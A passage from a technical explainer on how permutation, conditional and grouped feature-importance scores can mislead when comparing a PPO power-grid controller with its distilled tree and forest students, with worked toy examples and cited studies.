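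A PPO network can spread its reliance across correlated readings in many ways, whereas a single tree tends to split on one of them, which makes the others look unimportant. A low score for a line's loading may therefore mean that the network does not use that loading, or that it also uses the loadings of neighbouring lines, which rise and fall with it.

### Combinations that never occur

In the ten-state record, bus 2 usually occurs with high loading and bus 1 with low loading. Shuffling the bus breaks this link, so the shuffled states are, on average, spread evenly over the four combinations of bus and loading. The two rare combinations make up a fifth of the recorded states but an average of half the shuffled states.

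Most of the bus's score of 0.25 comes from one of these rare combinations. Shuffling changes 2.5 actions on average, and 2 of those are in low-loading states that it has moved from bus 1 to bus 2. The record contains only one real state with low loading on bus 2. If the controller held in such states instead of switching, the bus would score 0.

The problem is worse if the rare combinations are missing altogether. Suppose the record consists of five states with bus 2 and high loading, labelled "switch", and five with bus 1 and low loading, labelled "hold". Four rules fit this record perfectly.

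| The controller switches if | Importance of the bus | Importance of the loading |
|---|---|---|
| the bus is 2 or the loading is high | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the bus is 2 and the loading is high | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the bus is 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| the loading is high | 0 | 0.50 |

All four rules give the same action in every recorded state, so their scores differ only because of states that are not in the record. The training data do not show what to do in those states, so a controller's behaviour there depends on the learning algorithm. A tree needs only one test to separate the ten states, so it will follow one of the two rules that use a single observation. A network that gives both observations similar weight will follow one of the two rules that use both. If the network is the teacher and the tree is its student, their scores would differ even if they always chose the same action in service.

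### How flexible models overrate a correlated pair

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, tested the effect of correlation on data whose true structure they knew. They generated an outcome from ten features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature was spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ was small. All features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. The researchers trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 examples, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions.

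The first five features have equal weights, so they should tie. Without correlation, they tied in all three models. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above the other three, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger weight. The linear model's ranking did not change. The distortion therefore required both correlation and a model flexible enough to behave differently where it had no data.

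A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, so no training example combined a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. For such a point, a tree still predicts the average outcome in one of its leaves, where the training examples have either relatively high or relatively low values of both variables. In some trees, a test on $x_2$ determines which leaf is used. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changes the forest's prediction, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

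Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data from the smaller simulation and found that their predictions varied much more in the empty regions than near the data. A network's error depended more on the particular training run, while the forest's error was mainly a consistent bias. Two PPO teachers that behave alike on a real grid could therefore have different importance scores because they extrapolate differently.

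Borgonovo and colleagues compared three models on the same ten-feature design but got a different result for the network. Only their forest overrated the correlated pair, while the network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. The network's average squared error on new data was about 0.01, which equals the variance of the noise, so it had learned the linear relationship almost perfectly and could probably extend it correctly into the empty regions. A grid controller has no such simple formula to learn, and a grid state that cannot exist may have no correct action.

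### Why grid data are prone to this

The grid's topology, generator output and consumer demand almost completely determine the current in every line. Shuffling one line's loading can therefore produce physically impossible readings. Suppose a consumer draws 100 megawatts through two lines, which carry 60 and 40. If shuffling replaces the 60 with a reading of 20 from another time, the lines appear to deliver only 60 megawatts in total, although the consumer still draws 100.

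Shuffling can produce more direct contradictions in the observation vector from the study by Dmitruka and Freivalds. A disconnected line could have a loading of 90 per cent, or a line that has supposedly been overloaded for ten minutes could have a loading of 40 per cent. Shuffling a bus assignment has a similar effect, because the line loadings still correspond to the old topology.

The controller's behaviour also creates correlations. If it always reconfigures a substation before a certain line overloads, the record will contain hardly any states that combine a high loading on that line with the original topology, but shuffling the substation's bus assignments will create many such states.

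Selecting stressed states makes this worse for the students. If only one line in a state exceeds the 85 per cent threshold and shuffling replaces its loading with a low one, the result is a calm state, which the students' training data did not include. The line loadings' importance scores would then partly measure how the tree and the forest behave in calm states.

### Shuffling only among similar states

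*Conditional permutation* avoids impossible combinations by exchanging a feature's values only between states whose other features are similar. In the original ten-state example, an analyst can shuffle the bus separately within the five high-loading states and the five low-loading states, so every combination stays as common as before. Shuffling the high-loading group changes no actions. The low-loading group has only one bus 2 reading, which moves to another state four times in five and changes two actions each time it moves. The average is 1.6 changes in ten states, so the bus scores 0.16 instead of 0.25, and by symmetry so does the loading.

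The method is hard to apply to larger problems. Foote and Krizanc (2025) note in *TRIP* that it has worked well on data sets of up to about 500 examples but becomes impractical to compute as the sample grows. The grid study also has 174 features, so hardly any two states will be similar in all 173 features other than the one being shuffled. The analyst then needs a model that predicts which values of a feature are plausible given the rest.

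Fisher and colleagues proposed using a model to predict the feature from the other features, then shuffling the prediction errors (*residuals*) between states and adding them back to the predictions. This keeps the altered values closer to the data, but can still produce impossible ones. In the ten states, the average bus number is 1.8 when the loading is high and 1.2 when it is low. The single low-loading state with bus 2 therefore has a residual of 0.8. If shuffling gives this residual to a high-loading state, that state's bus number becomes 2.6, which doesn't match any busbar.

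Borgonovo and colleagues reduce the problem by working with ranks rather than raw values. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace each value with the value at the same quantile of a standard normal distribution, so that a median reading becomes 0.
2. Predict each transformed feature from the other transformed features, using a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals between examples and add them to the predictions.
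4. Convert each result back to the original value at the same quantile.

The last step keeps every altered value within the feature's recorded range. The paper also proves that the altered examples follow the same joint distribution as the originals if a *Gaussian copula* describes the dependence between the features, meaning the transformed features are jointly normal. This is a strong assumption for a power grid. Line loadings might satisfy it roughly, but a bus assignment has only two values, so most of its ranks are tied and its quantiles are poorly defined.

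Another method from Borgonovo and colleagues replaces the shuffled values with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of features that preserve their correlations with one another. Knockoffs also require a model of the joint distribution, and the paper's guarantee for them again assumes a Gaussian copula.

### How much the restrictions change the scores

Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the conditional scores that a perfect model should have in the ten-feature simulation. With independent features, the correct score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.167. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.033, because only the variation in one feature that the other cannot predict contributes to the score. Both restricted methods came close to these values for the linear model and the network, while the forest's scores varied more.

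They also applied the methods to the Boston Housing data, which describe 506 areas by 13 features and their typical house prices. In a linear regression with interaction terms, ordinary shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large plots as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a mean squared error of only about 84, the variance of the prices, so a score of 220 implies predictions far outside the range of real prices. Shuffling the residuals after the transformation reduced the score to 0.72 and made property tax and access to highways the most important features.

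The knockoffs reduced the same score only to 54, 75 times 0.72. Both methods are meant to keep the altered data realistic, so a restricted score also depends on how well the chosen method models the dependence between the features.

The other two models' scores were less distorted. The network's score for highway access was about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with the transformed residuals, and the forest's scores changed much less. But in the ten-feature simulation, the forest's scores were the most distorted. A forest predicts averages of training outcomes, so it cannot predict a price outside their range, but it can still return the wrong average. An analyst therefore cannot assume that one type of model always extrapolates more safely than another.

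The impossible states that shuffling creates distort some importance scores more than others. When a policy with discrete actions is scored by the share of actions that change, each impossible state adds at most one changed action, just as an ordinary state does. A few impossible states could dominate an average KL divergence, however, because the divergence has no upper limit.

SHAP has the same problem because its usual computation also combines feature values from different examples. For one area with a typical price of $8,800, Borgonovo and colleagues found that the regression's SHAP calculation used predictions as low as about −$1 million.

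Another way to stay near the data is to change a feature by only a small amount. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two scores that compare a model's outputs at the two ends of a narrow interval around each recorded value. One gave results far from correct, and both depend on the width of the intervals. Such scores work poorly for a policy with thresholds, because most small changes do not cross one. They also work poorly for discrete features such as a line's busbar, because there is no small change between busbar 1 and busbar 2.

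### Retraining without the feature

A model retrained without a feature receives no false values of it, so impossible combinations don't arise. In the ten-state example, a tree that can use only the loading still gives the right action in nine states, so removing the bus lowers agreement by 0.1, as does removing the loading.

Retraining a model after shuffling a feature can change the importance ranking considerably. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked among the more important features when they shuffled it in the already trained forest, but it became quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Other features, such as the season, presumably supplied much of the same information.

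In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, Pagliaro and La Barbera (2026) report preliminary results for classifiers that distinguish gamma rays from other particles in simulated telescope images. One input, image density, is calculated from the image's brightness, width and length, much as line loadings follow from other grid quantities. Retraining the classifiers without density reduced the quality score by at most about 0.3, from baselines between 2.5 and 6.7. They argue that permutation importance would overstate density's relevance by treating it as independent of the other inputs.

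The rankings differed between models even though no model had to extrapolate. With data from several telescopes, image width was the most important feature for a random forest, and removing it lowered the quality score by 1.44. For LightGBM, a gradient boosting model, removing width lowered the score by only 0.13, while removing a distance measure lowered it by 1.02. Models trained on the same data can therefore depend on different features for reasons other than extrapolation.

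The amount of computation needed for retraining depends on the model. Pagliaro and La Barbera consider one new training run per feature manageable for the ten or so features typical of their field. Retraining a distilled tree 174 times would also be manageable, but retraining the PPO teacher would take 174 runs of 200,000 steps each, and several times more runs to average out differences between random seeds. The scores would also describe the new controllers, not the original teacher.

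### A test for extrapolation

These drawbacks make it useful to know in advance whether ordinary shuffling is likely to mislead. Foote and Krizanc designed TRIP to test this for trees and forests. A tree's prediction for an example depends only on the training examples in the leaf the example reaches. TRIP measures the average distance between a shuffled example and those training examples. A large distance means the prediction comes from training examples unlike the shuffled one.

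Shuffling even an independent feature produces some distance, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers to the data before training and use it as a baseline. They test whether shuffling a real feature produces larger distances than shuffling the random column. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the two produced equal distances on average.

In a simulation with 500 examples and two features correlated at 0.75, a test for dependence between features gave p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for that pair, while the median p-value for every independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated. Another simulation had eight features, six in two correlated groups and two independent. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the independent features as the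 least important, while conditional permutation importance ranked them as the most important.

TRIP has limits for control. A PPO network has no leaves, so the test could be used only on the students, and only after retraining them with the random column. Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. In simulations with up to 250 features and at most 150 examples, the test increasingly failed to distinguish dependent features from the random column. Foote and Krizanc suggest first compressing the data into a few combined features, but a student trained on those would no longer use the readings an operator wants to know about. A grid record would contain many more states, but larger samples improved the results only slightly.

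Foote and Krizanc judge their test by treating conditional permutation importance as the correct answer. A low p-value therefore indicates that the ordinary and conditional scores may differ, but it does not establish that an analyst needs the conditional score.

### What ordinary shuffling still measures

A good argument for keeping the unrestricted score is that it can correctly describe what a rule computes when the conditional score does not. In the record with only two combinations, shuffling the bus among states with the same loading changes nothing, so the conditional score of the bus is zero for all four rules, even the one that switches whenever the bus is 2 and ignores the loading. Unrestricted shuffling gives the bus 0.5 for that rule and 0 for the rule that ignores the bus.

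An unrestricted score of zero means only that the feature has no effect when combined with the recorded values of the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that this score, measured by squared changes in the output, is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature, but the three agreeing sensors show a limit to this result. The majority rule depends on each sensor when the other two disagree. Shuffling one sensor never makes the other two disagree, so each sensor scores zero.

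Impossible combinations of readings can also occur in practice. A faulty current sensor may report 20 per cent on a line loaded to 95 per cent, and an attacker could falsify the same reading. To learn how a controller would respond, an engineer needs to test it on readings that contradict one another. Ordinary shuffling produces such readings, although a test with realistic faults would be better.

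The conditional score measures the information in a feature that the policy could not recover from the other features. This is useful for deciding which sensors a redesigned controller could do without, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which readings the current controller uses. Because topology, generation and demand almost fully determine the line loadings, conditional shuffling would barely change any single loading. Each loading could then have a conditional score near zero, even for a PPO policy that chose every action from line loadings alone.

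Computing both the unrestricted and conditional scores can distinguish some of these cases. A high unrestricted score with a conditional score near zero suggests that the policy uses the feature but that other features contain the same information. The three sensors, however, score zero on both measures, and only shuffling them together shows that the controller depends on them.

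## How can grouping by observation type mislead?

Shuffling observations in groups reveals reliance on redundant sensors and also shortens the ranking. For the grid controllers, a chart by observation type has nine bars instead of 174. But the same policy can produce very different charts, depending on how the analyst calculates a group's score and which features share a group.

### Shuffling a whole group

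Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, extended permutation importance from single features to groups. They apply the same random order to every feature in a group $J$, so each state receives the group's complete set of values from one other state. If $s_{k,J}$ is the score after the $k$-th such shuffle, the *grouped permutation importance* is

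$$I_J = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,J}$$

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines the measure for any model, so it also works for a PPO network.

Shuffling a group's features together preserves the relationships within the group and breaks only those between the group and the other features. If all 20 line loadings in a state are replaced with those from one other state, the new loadings are a set that really occurred, but they may be inconsistent with the original state's topology.

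Grouping also makes it more practical to measure the loss of return, because testing nine observation types takes about a nineteenth of the time that testing 174 single features would take.

### Why single scores do not add up

A simpler way to score a group is to add up the scores of its features. Gregorutti and colleagues prove that, for squared error, this sum equals the joint score if the features are independent and each makes a separate, additive contribution to the output.

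Correlation breaks this equality even in a linear model. If $\alpha_J$ contains the weights of the group's features and the model has learned the true relationship, the joint score is

$$I_J = 2\,\alpha_J^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_J)\,\alpha_J$$

Two features with variance 1 and weight 1 each score 2. Their joint score is 4 if they are independent and 7.6 if their correlation is 0.9. At the same correlation, changing one weight to −1 leaves the individual scores at 2 but lowers the joint score to 0.4, because the two features' contributions almost cancel out.

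The gap can be even larger for policies with discrete actions. Each score below is the share of actions that change, compared with the policy's own actions. In every example except the ten-state rule, each busbar appears in half of the states.

| Policy | Each feature alone | Sum | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority of three sensors that always agree | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ten-state rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
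| Switches if two independent bus readings differ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Switches if four elements, which always share a busbar, are on different busbars | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

For the two independent readings, shuffling either one changes the result of the comparison half the time, and so does shuffling both. Adding their separate importances therefore counts the same reliance twice.

The four-element example reflects how the simulator represents a grid. In the encoding that Grid2Op (2024) documents, two elements of a substation connect to each other only if they have the same bus number. The topology is therefore the same whether all four elements are on busbar 1 or busbar 2. Shuffling one element's bus number splits the substation in half of the states and triggers a switch, so each element scores 0.50. The four scores add up to 2.00, although a policy cannot change more than 100 per cent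 of its actions. Shuffling the four elements together keeps them on the same busbar, so the policy's actions don't change and the group scores 0. Mistakenly shuffling them in four different orders would give the group a score of 0.875.

A policy that responds to the physical topology has to compare bus numbers with one another, so adding up their scores can overstate the importance of topology. Line loadings tend to rise and fall together, so adding up their scores can understate how much a policy relies on them as a group.

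The sum and the joint score for the ten-state rule are close only because two errors nearly cancel. In the four states with bus 2 and high loading, no single shuffle changes the action, but a joint shuffle changes 1.6 actions on average. In the four "hold" states, the single shuffles cause 4 changes in total, while a joint shuffle causes 2.4.

In simulations with random forests, Gregorutti and colleagues found errors in both directions. When all features in a group were useful and positively correlated, the joint score was higher than the sum. When only one feature in a correlated group was useful, the sum was clearly higher, because the useless features also received importance. The joint score stayed about the same as that group grew from 2 to 16 features.

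### What Gini sums hide

Gini importance does not have this problem, because each test's decrease in impurity counts toward exactly one feature. So if each feature belongs to exactly one group, the group scores add up to the tree's total, which is 0.48 for both ten-state trees.

Adding up Gini scores corrects for masking within a group. If two sensors in the same group report the same bus, the group's total is the same whichever one the tree tests. But the sum cannot correct for masking between groups. If the bus is in the topology group and the loading is in the line-loading group, topology gets two thirds of the importance in one ten-state tree and one third in the other.

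The division of Gini importance between groups can be even more arbitrary when a policy compares two features. Suppose a tree imitates a policy that switches when two independent readings differ. The tree's first test, on one reading, leaves equal numbers of "switch" and "hold" states in both branches, so it reduces no impurity and receives no importance. The tests on the other reading then remove all the impurity. If the readings belong to different observation types, one type receives all the importance and the other receives none, although the policy depends on both.

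Summing a group's scores also adds up the small scores that useless features get by chance. Wehenkel, Sutera and colleagues (2018) warn in *Random Forests Based Group Importance Scores and Their Statistical Interpretation* that this favours large groups, because a forest has more opportunities to test their features.

### Groups of unequal size

The observation types in the grid study differ greatly in size. The Grid2Op documentation gives the length of each type in terms of the number of lines, generators, loads and substations. The table below shows the resulting counts for the 14-bus grid. The last column shows how many features of each type a random selection of 20 would contain on average.

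| Observation type | Features | Expected in a random top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Topology vector | 57 | 6.6 |
| Line loading | 20 | 2.3 |
| Line status | 20 | 2.3 |
| Time in overload | 20 | 2.3 |
| Waiting time for lines | 20 | 2.3 |
| Waiting time for substations | 14 | 1.6 |
| Load power | 11 | 1.3 |
| Generator power | 6 | 0.7 |
| Actual dispatch | 6 | 0.7 |

The tree's 20 highest Gini scores included 14 bus assignments and two line loadings. Fourteen is far more than the 6.6 bus assignments expected by chance (standard deviation about 2). But two is almost exactly the number of line loadings expected by chance, so the top 20 is not evidence that the tree makes little use of line loadings as a type.

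This comparison assumes that every feature has an equal chance of a high score, but a feature that never varies always scores zero. Actual dispatch should always be zero, and line status, overload times and waiting times may rarely change in the recorded states. If only the other 94 features varied enough to be useful, a random top 20 would contain on average 12.1 bus assignments and 4.3 line loadings, so 14 bus assignments would be unremarkable. But many bus assignments may also have stayed the same, which would make 14 more surprising. The number of features that vary is therefore a better basis for comparison than the total number.

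Group size also affects how far a reader can trust Dmitruka and Freivalds's finding that line loadings mattered more than topology in PPO, while topology mattered more in the students. Their group scores could be sums, means or joint scores, and line loadings have far fewer features than topology. If the scores are sums, line loadings would also have the higher mean in PPO, but the students' preference for topology might disappear with means. If the scores are means, the students' preference would also hold for sums, but PPO's preference for line loadings might not. A joint shuffle could produce a different order altogether.

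#### Means and maxima

Wehenkel and colleagues compared the sum, mean and maximum of the Gini scores in each group, using simulated data with 500 features in 50 groups of random size. The mean ranked the relevant groups best in every setting and the sum ranked them worst. The sum did especially badly when the forest chose the feature for each test entirely at random, and in that case the sums were strongly correlated with group size.

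This result may not carry over to a grid controller. In the simulations, every feature in a relevant group was a noisy copy of a variable that helped to determine the label, so averaging their scores was appropriate. In a controller, one bus assignment might matter and the other 56 might not. If that feature scored 0.5 and the others 0, the mean would be only 0.009. The maximum would be 0.5 whether one feature or all 57 had that score.

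Wehenkel and colleagues also adapted a statistical check that could be useful for student forests. It adds a shuffled copy of every group to the data, retrains the forest many times, and counts how often any shuffled group ranks above a given real one. In a simulation with five relevant groups and 100 examples, it identified an average of 2.7 relevant groups using means and 2.0 using sums, and no irrelevant ones. The check requires retraining, so it cannot be applied to an existing PPO teacher.

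#### Dividing a joint score by group size

Gregorutti and colleagues divide the joint score by the number of features when they compare groups of different sizes. They do this because they are selecting features for a model, and the smaller of two equally important groups gives a simpler model.

Dividing a group's importance by its number of features can mislead someone who wants to know what an existing model uses. In a simulation by Au and colleagues, one group had six features, of which two affected the outcome, and another had two features, of which one did. All three useful features had the same weight. The larger group's Shapley-based importance score was about twice the smaller group's, but dividing each score by group size reversed the order.

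For the grid, dividing each group's score by its number of features would multiply the ratio of the line-loading score to the topology score by 2.85. If shuffling all line loadings changed more than 35 per cent of a policy's actions, topology could then not rank higher even if shuffling it changed every action. Adding useless features to a group would also lower its score, although the policy would rely on the group just as much.

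A larger group does not always get a higher joint score, even when the score is not divided by the number of features. In the bicycle-traffic study by Kaiser and colleagues, the time group had only five features but ranked second, behind app-based cycling data with 91 and ahead of infrastructure with 31. These counts are from before the researchers selected features for each model.

#### Correlation within a group

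Groups of equal size can also differ in importance because their features are correlated to different degrees. Au and colleagues simulated three groups that affected the outcome through the same formula but had high, medium and low internal correlation. In a random forest, the permutation-based importance of the least correlated group was less than half that of the most correlated one. The forest also used features from the most correlated group more often for the first test, including features with no influence on the outcome.

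Part of the difference between the three groups may be real, although Au and colleagues treat the groups as equally important and the difference as a distortion. Two of the features in the formula had weights of −4 and −6, so their combined effect varies more when they rise and fall together. This larger variation also raises the joint score for a linear model. Similarly, line loadings may score highly as a group partly because demand moves them together.

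### Observation types that overlap

Grouping by type works best if each type contains different information, but the grid's observation types overlap. When a line disconnects, its status changes to false, the bus numbers at both of its ends change to −1, and its loading falls to zero because it carries no current. Four features from three observation types then all indicate the same disconnection.

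A policy could respond to disconnected lines even if no single observation type appears to matter. Suppose a line is disconnected in 10 per cent of states, and a policy switches if at least two of three observation types (line status, topology and line loadings) indicate this. Shuffling any one type never changes the action, because the other two still determine it. Each type therefore scores 0, but shuffling all three together changes 18 per cent of the actions.

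Au and colleagues describe a Shapley-based score that can detect this kind of reliance. The calculation starts with all groups shuffled, restores them one at a time, and averages each group's contribution over every possible order. In the example, restoring one type has no effect, because the other two both still indicate the wrong action. Restoring a second type brings back the correct action, and restoring the third changes nothing. Each type is restored second in a third of all orders, so each scores 0.06, and the three scores add up to the full 0.18. With nine observation types, an exact calculation needs 512 combinations of intact and shuffled groups, which is feasible on recorded states but would be impossible for 174 single features.

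Overlap can also make redundant groups look indispensable. In another simulation, Au and colleagues created three groups of ten features, the second made up of near-copies of the first. They trained a support vector machine, a model without decision trees, and measured each group's importance by shuffling its features together and by retraining without them.

| Group | Joint shuffling | Retraining without the group |
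|---|---|---|
| First group | 2.64 | −0.01 |
| Near-copies of the first group | 2.57 | 0.00 |
| Independent group | 1.75 | 1.01 |

The two redundant groups rank highest by joint shuffling because the trained model uses both. But removing either one makes no difference to a retrained model, which can use the other.

### Other ways to divide the same features

Even without any overlap, grouping by type answers only one of several reasonable questions. Gregorutti and colleagues, for example, predicted aircraft landing distance from curves recorded during the approach, such as altitude and airspeed, and represented each curve by coefficients for particular frequencies and times. They grouped the coefficients by curve to find which measurements mattered, and by time to find when they mattered. Altitude was most informative well before touchdown and again just before it.

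#### By location

An operator might prefer to know which part of the grid a controller responds to. Grid2Op, the simulator, makes it easy to group features by substation because it stores the bus numbers of each substation's elements next to one another. According to the Grid2Op tutorial, substation 8 has five elements (one load and the ends of lines 10, 11, 16 and 19). Its group could include 23 features from seven observation types: five bus assignments, the power of the load, the substation's waiting time, and the loading, status, overload time and waiting time of each of the four lines.

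Grouping features by location instead of type could change how much the teacher and students appear to differ. The teacher's top feature is the loading of line 11, which belongs to the group for substation 8 in the simulator's numbering. The students' top feature is the bus assignment of element 8. If element 8 is also in that group, a chart by location might show agreement where the chart by type shows a shift. If it belongs to substation 1, the difference could remain.

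Every line connects two substations, so its loading belongs to both. For example, line 11 runs from substation 8 to substation 13, and its loading could be in both groups. An analyst can still shuffle each group separately, but the scores are no longer shares of a total because some features count twice.

#### By correlation

Alternatively, an algorithm can group strongly correlated features. Related features then move together when the analyst shuffles them, which produces fewer contradictory states. Au and colleagues note that methods assuming independent features can give more meaningful results for such groups.

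For the grid, however, these groups would probably mix observation types, because topology and consumer demand largely determine line loadings. A chart of such groups could not show whether a controller relies on loadings or on topology. The groups might also be hard to name. Wehenkel and colleagues, who studied brain scans for signs of future Alzheimer's disease, mainly used the 116 regions of an anatomical atlas because they were easier to interpret than groups found by clustering.

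Correlations also depend on the policy that produced the data, so an analyst comparing a teacher with its students should define the groups once and use them for all policies.

#### Groups in additive models

A recent method handles overlapping groups by using a simpler kind of model. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, study models that add up a separate contribution $f_j(x_j)$ from each feature. They define a group's importance as the average size of its combined contribution over $n$ examples:

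$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{ij})\Big|$$

The analyst can choose the groups after training, and a feature can belong to several of them. Adding features that contribute nothing leaves a group's score unchanged, however large the group becomes, whereas a mean would be diluted.

A group's score can never exceed the sum of its features' scores, but it can be much smaller. Bosschieter and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of a disease, and medication, which lowers it. In their simulations, two independent features with opposite effects had a group score only slightly higher than either feature's score. When the two features were strongly correlated, the group scored lower than either one because their contributions mostly cancelled. In unusual cases, a group can score higher than the model's full set of features, so a group's score can't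 always be meaningfully described as a share of the total.

This method cannot be applied directly to PPO or its students, because their outputs do not consist of separate contributions. A low group score also means only that the group's combined effect on the output is small in the recorded data. If two large contributions cancel out, a fault in one sensor could still change the output considerably. Anyone concerned about faulty sensors would therefore need the single-feature scores as well.

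### What a grouped chart must state

Readers can interpret a grouped chart only if they are told whether each bar is a joint score, sum, mean or maximum, and whether it was divided by group size. For joint scores, the analyst should also confirm that the same permutation was applied to every feature in a group, because using different permutations raised the score of the four busbar readings from 0 to 0.875.

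The chart should also give the number of features in each group and how many of them vary in the states used. If groups overlap or it is not obvious which features belong to which group, readers need a list of the features in each. In a chart by location, for example, they need to know whether the loading of line 11 is counted under substation 8, substation 13 or both.

A bar for all features shuffled together would show how far the score can fall, giving readers something to compare the other bars with. The chart should also list the settings that any permutation score depends on, including the reference action, the states and the number of shuffles.

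Finally, a group's score can come from a single feature. The students' high score for topology might reflect a general reliance on the grid's configuration, or mainly the bus assignment of element 8. To distinguish these cases, an analyst can shuffle the other 56 bus assignments together while leaving element 8 unchanged. If few actions change, "element 8" would be a more accurate label for the bar than "topology".

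## Does a different ranking mean that teacher and student decide differently?

Two policies can have opposite importance rankings and still choose the same action in every state they encounter. In the toy record where bus 2 always comes with high loading and bus 1 with low loading, a teacher that uses only the loading and a student that uses only the bus agree in every state, even though they have opposite rankings.

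The opposite rankings correctly describe two different functions, but the policies choose different actions only in the states where bus and loading conflict. If demand falls while the line is on bus 2, the teacher holds and the student switches needlessly. If the loading rises on bus 1, the teacher switches and the student does nothing. An importance ranking doesn't show how common such states will be in service.

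Two other rules fit the same record, and the conflicting states separate all four.

| The controller switches if | Bus 2, low loading | Bus 1, high loading |
|---|---|---|
| the loading is high (teacher) | hold | switch |
| the bus is 2 (student) | switch | hold |
| either is true | switch | switch |
| both are true | hold | hold |

Similar rankings don't guarantee similar decisions either. The last two rules have identical importance scores, 0.25 for each observation, but they choose opposite actions in both kinds of conflicting state. The teacher and the last rule have different scores, but they choose different actions in only one of these kinds.

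### Equally good policies with different rankings

*Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the *Rashomon effect* as two models making similar predictions for the same input while ranking the features differently. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film about a crime seen from four perspectives.

Fisher and colleagues define the set of equally good models with a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$:

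$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the loss and $Z$ is a randomly drawn example. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's importance within this set. If the teacher is the reference and the loss is the share of states where a student chooses a different action, the set contains every student that differs from the teacher in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of states. For the toy record, the set contains all four rules even at a tolerance of zero, so the importance of either observation ranges from 0 to 0.5.

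The two separate ranges don't show that no rule can score zero on both observations. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) keeps this information by recording each good model's reliance on all features as a vector. The toy rules have the vectors (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0), so a rule that relies less on the bus has to rely more on the loading.

In the grid study, the tree departed from PPO's most probable action in 21.7% of test states and the forest in 36.7%, so the tolerance would have to be at least that large to include each of them. With tolerances this large, the set could include trees with very different rankings. Researchers could look for such trees by training many, some without the topology vector, and keeping those that match the teacher at least as often as the published tree. If line loadings ranked first in some of these, the published tree's reliance on topology would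 be only one of several ways to imitate the teacher equally well. If line loadings ranked first in none, imitation by a tree of this size would probably depend on topology.

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) develops a framework for computing a feature's importance across all models in the set. It also reports that existing importance measures are unstable when computed for such a set, so researchers would need to repeat the search on states from other runs.

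Agreement on recorded states is a weak standard for comparing policies, because small differences can lead them to different states. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) applies a stricter standard by comparing policies that induce the same Markov chain, meaning they reach the same states and move between them with the same probabilities. Using model checking, which calculates these probabilities exactly, the study confirmed that such policies can have different feature attributions. Ordinary test runs cannot distinguish these policies, but they behaved differently when conditions changed.

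### Readings that record past actions

Readings often coincide because a controller's actions affect what it observes next. A policy may then choose its next action based on the observed effects of its last one, and it can perform well as long as those effects remain a reliable guide.

Dennis Gross describes a possible case in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The simulator, built from about 17,000 patient records, has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 readings. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Gross first trained a network to copy an optimal policy, then trained it further with PPO for 25,000 episodes. During the PPO training, a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one.

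The resulting policy gave simulated patients a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this simulator (the lowest is 0.633). But it relied heavily on one reading, the total fluid dose over the previous four hours. Gross cut each input's connections to the network in turn and recalculated survival, which fell most when he cut the previous dose. As a cross-check, he used permutation importance, which ranked this reading first in 93.4 per cent of states. He concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which can't be seen from the survival figure.

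Cutting inputs provides evidence about outcomes, and because survival is calculated exactly, the result doesn't depend on a chance selection of test runs. The test still involves extrapolation, however, since cutting an input has the same effect as feeding the network a constant zero, which can contradict a patient's other readings just as shuffling can.

The result may also reflect something other than self-imitation, because the "previous dose" may differ from the dose the policy has just given. Each of the 716 states represents a cluster of similar patient records, and its readings are the cluster's central values, so the previous dose is typical of the real patients in that cluster. The policy might use it partly as a label that helps to identify the state. Either way, the policy could fail on patients whose past treatment and current condition are related differently, but Gross did not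 test it on such patients.

### Causal confusion in imitation

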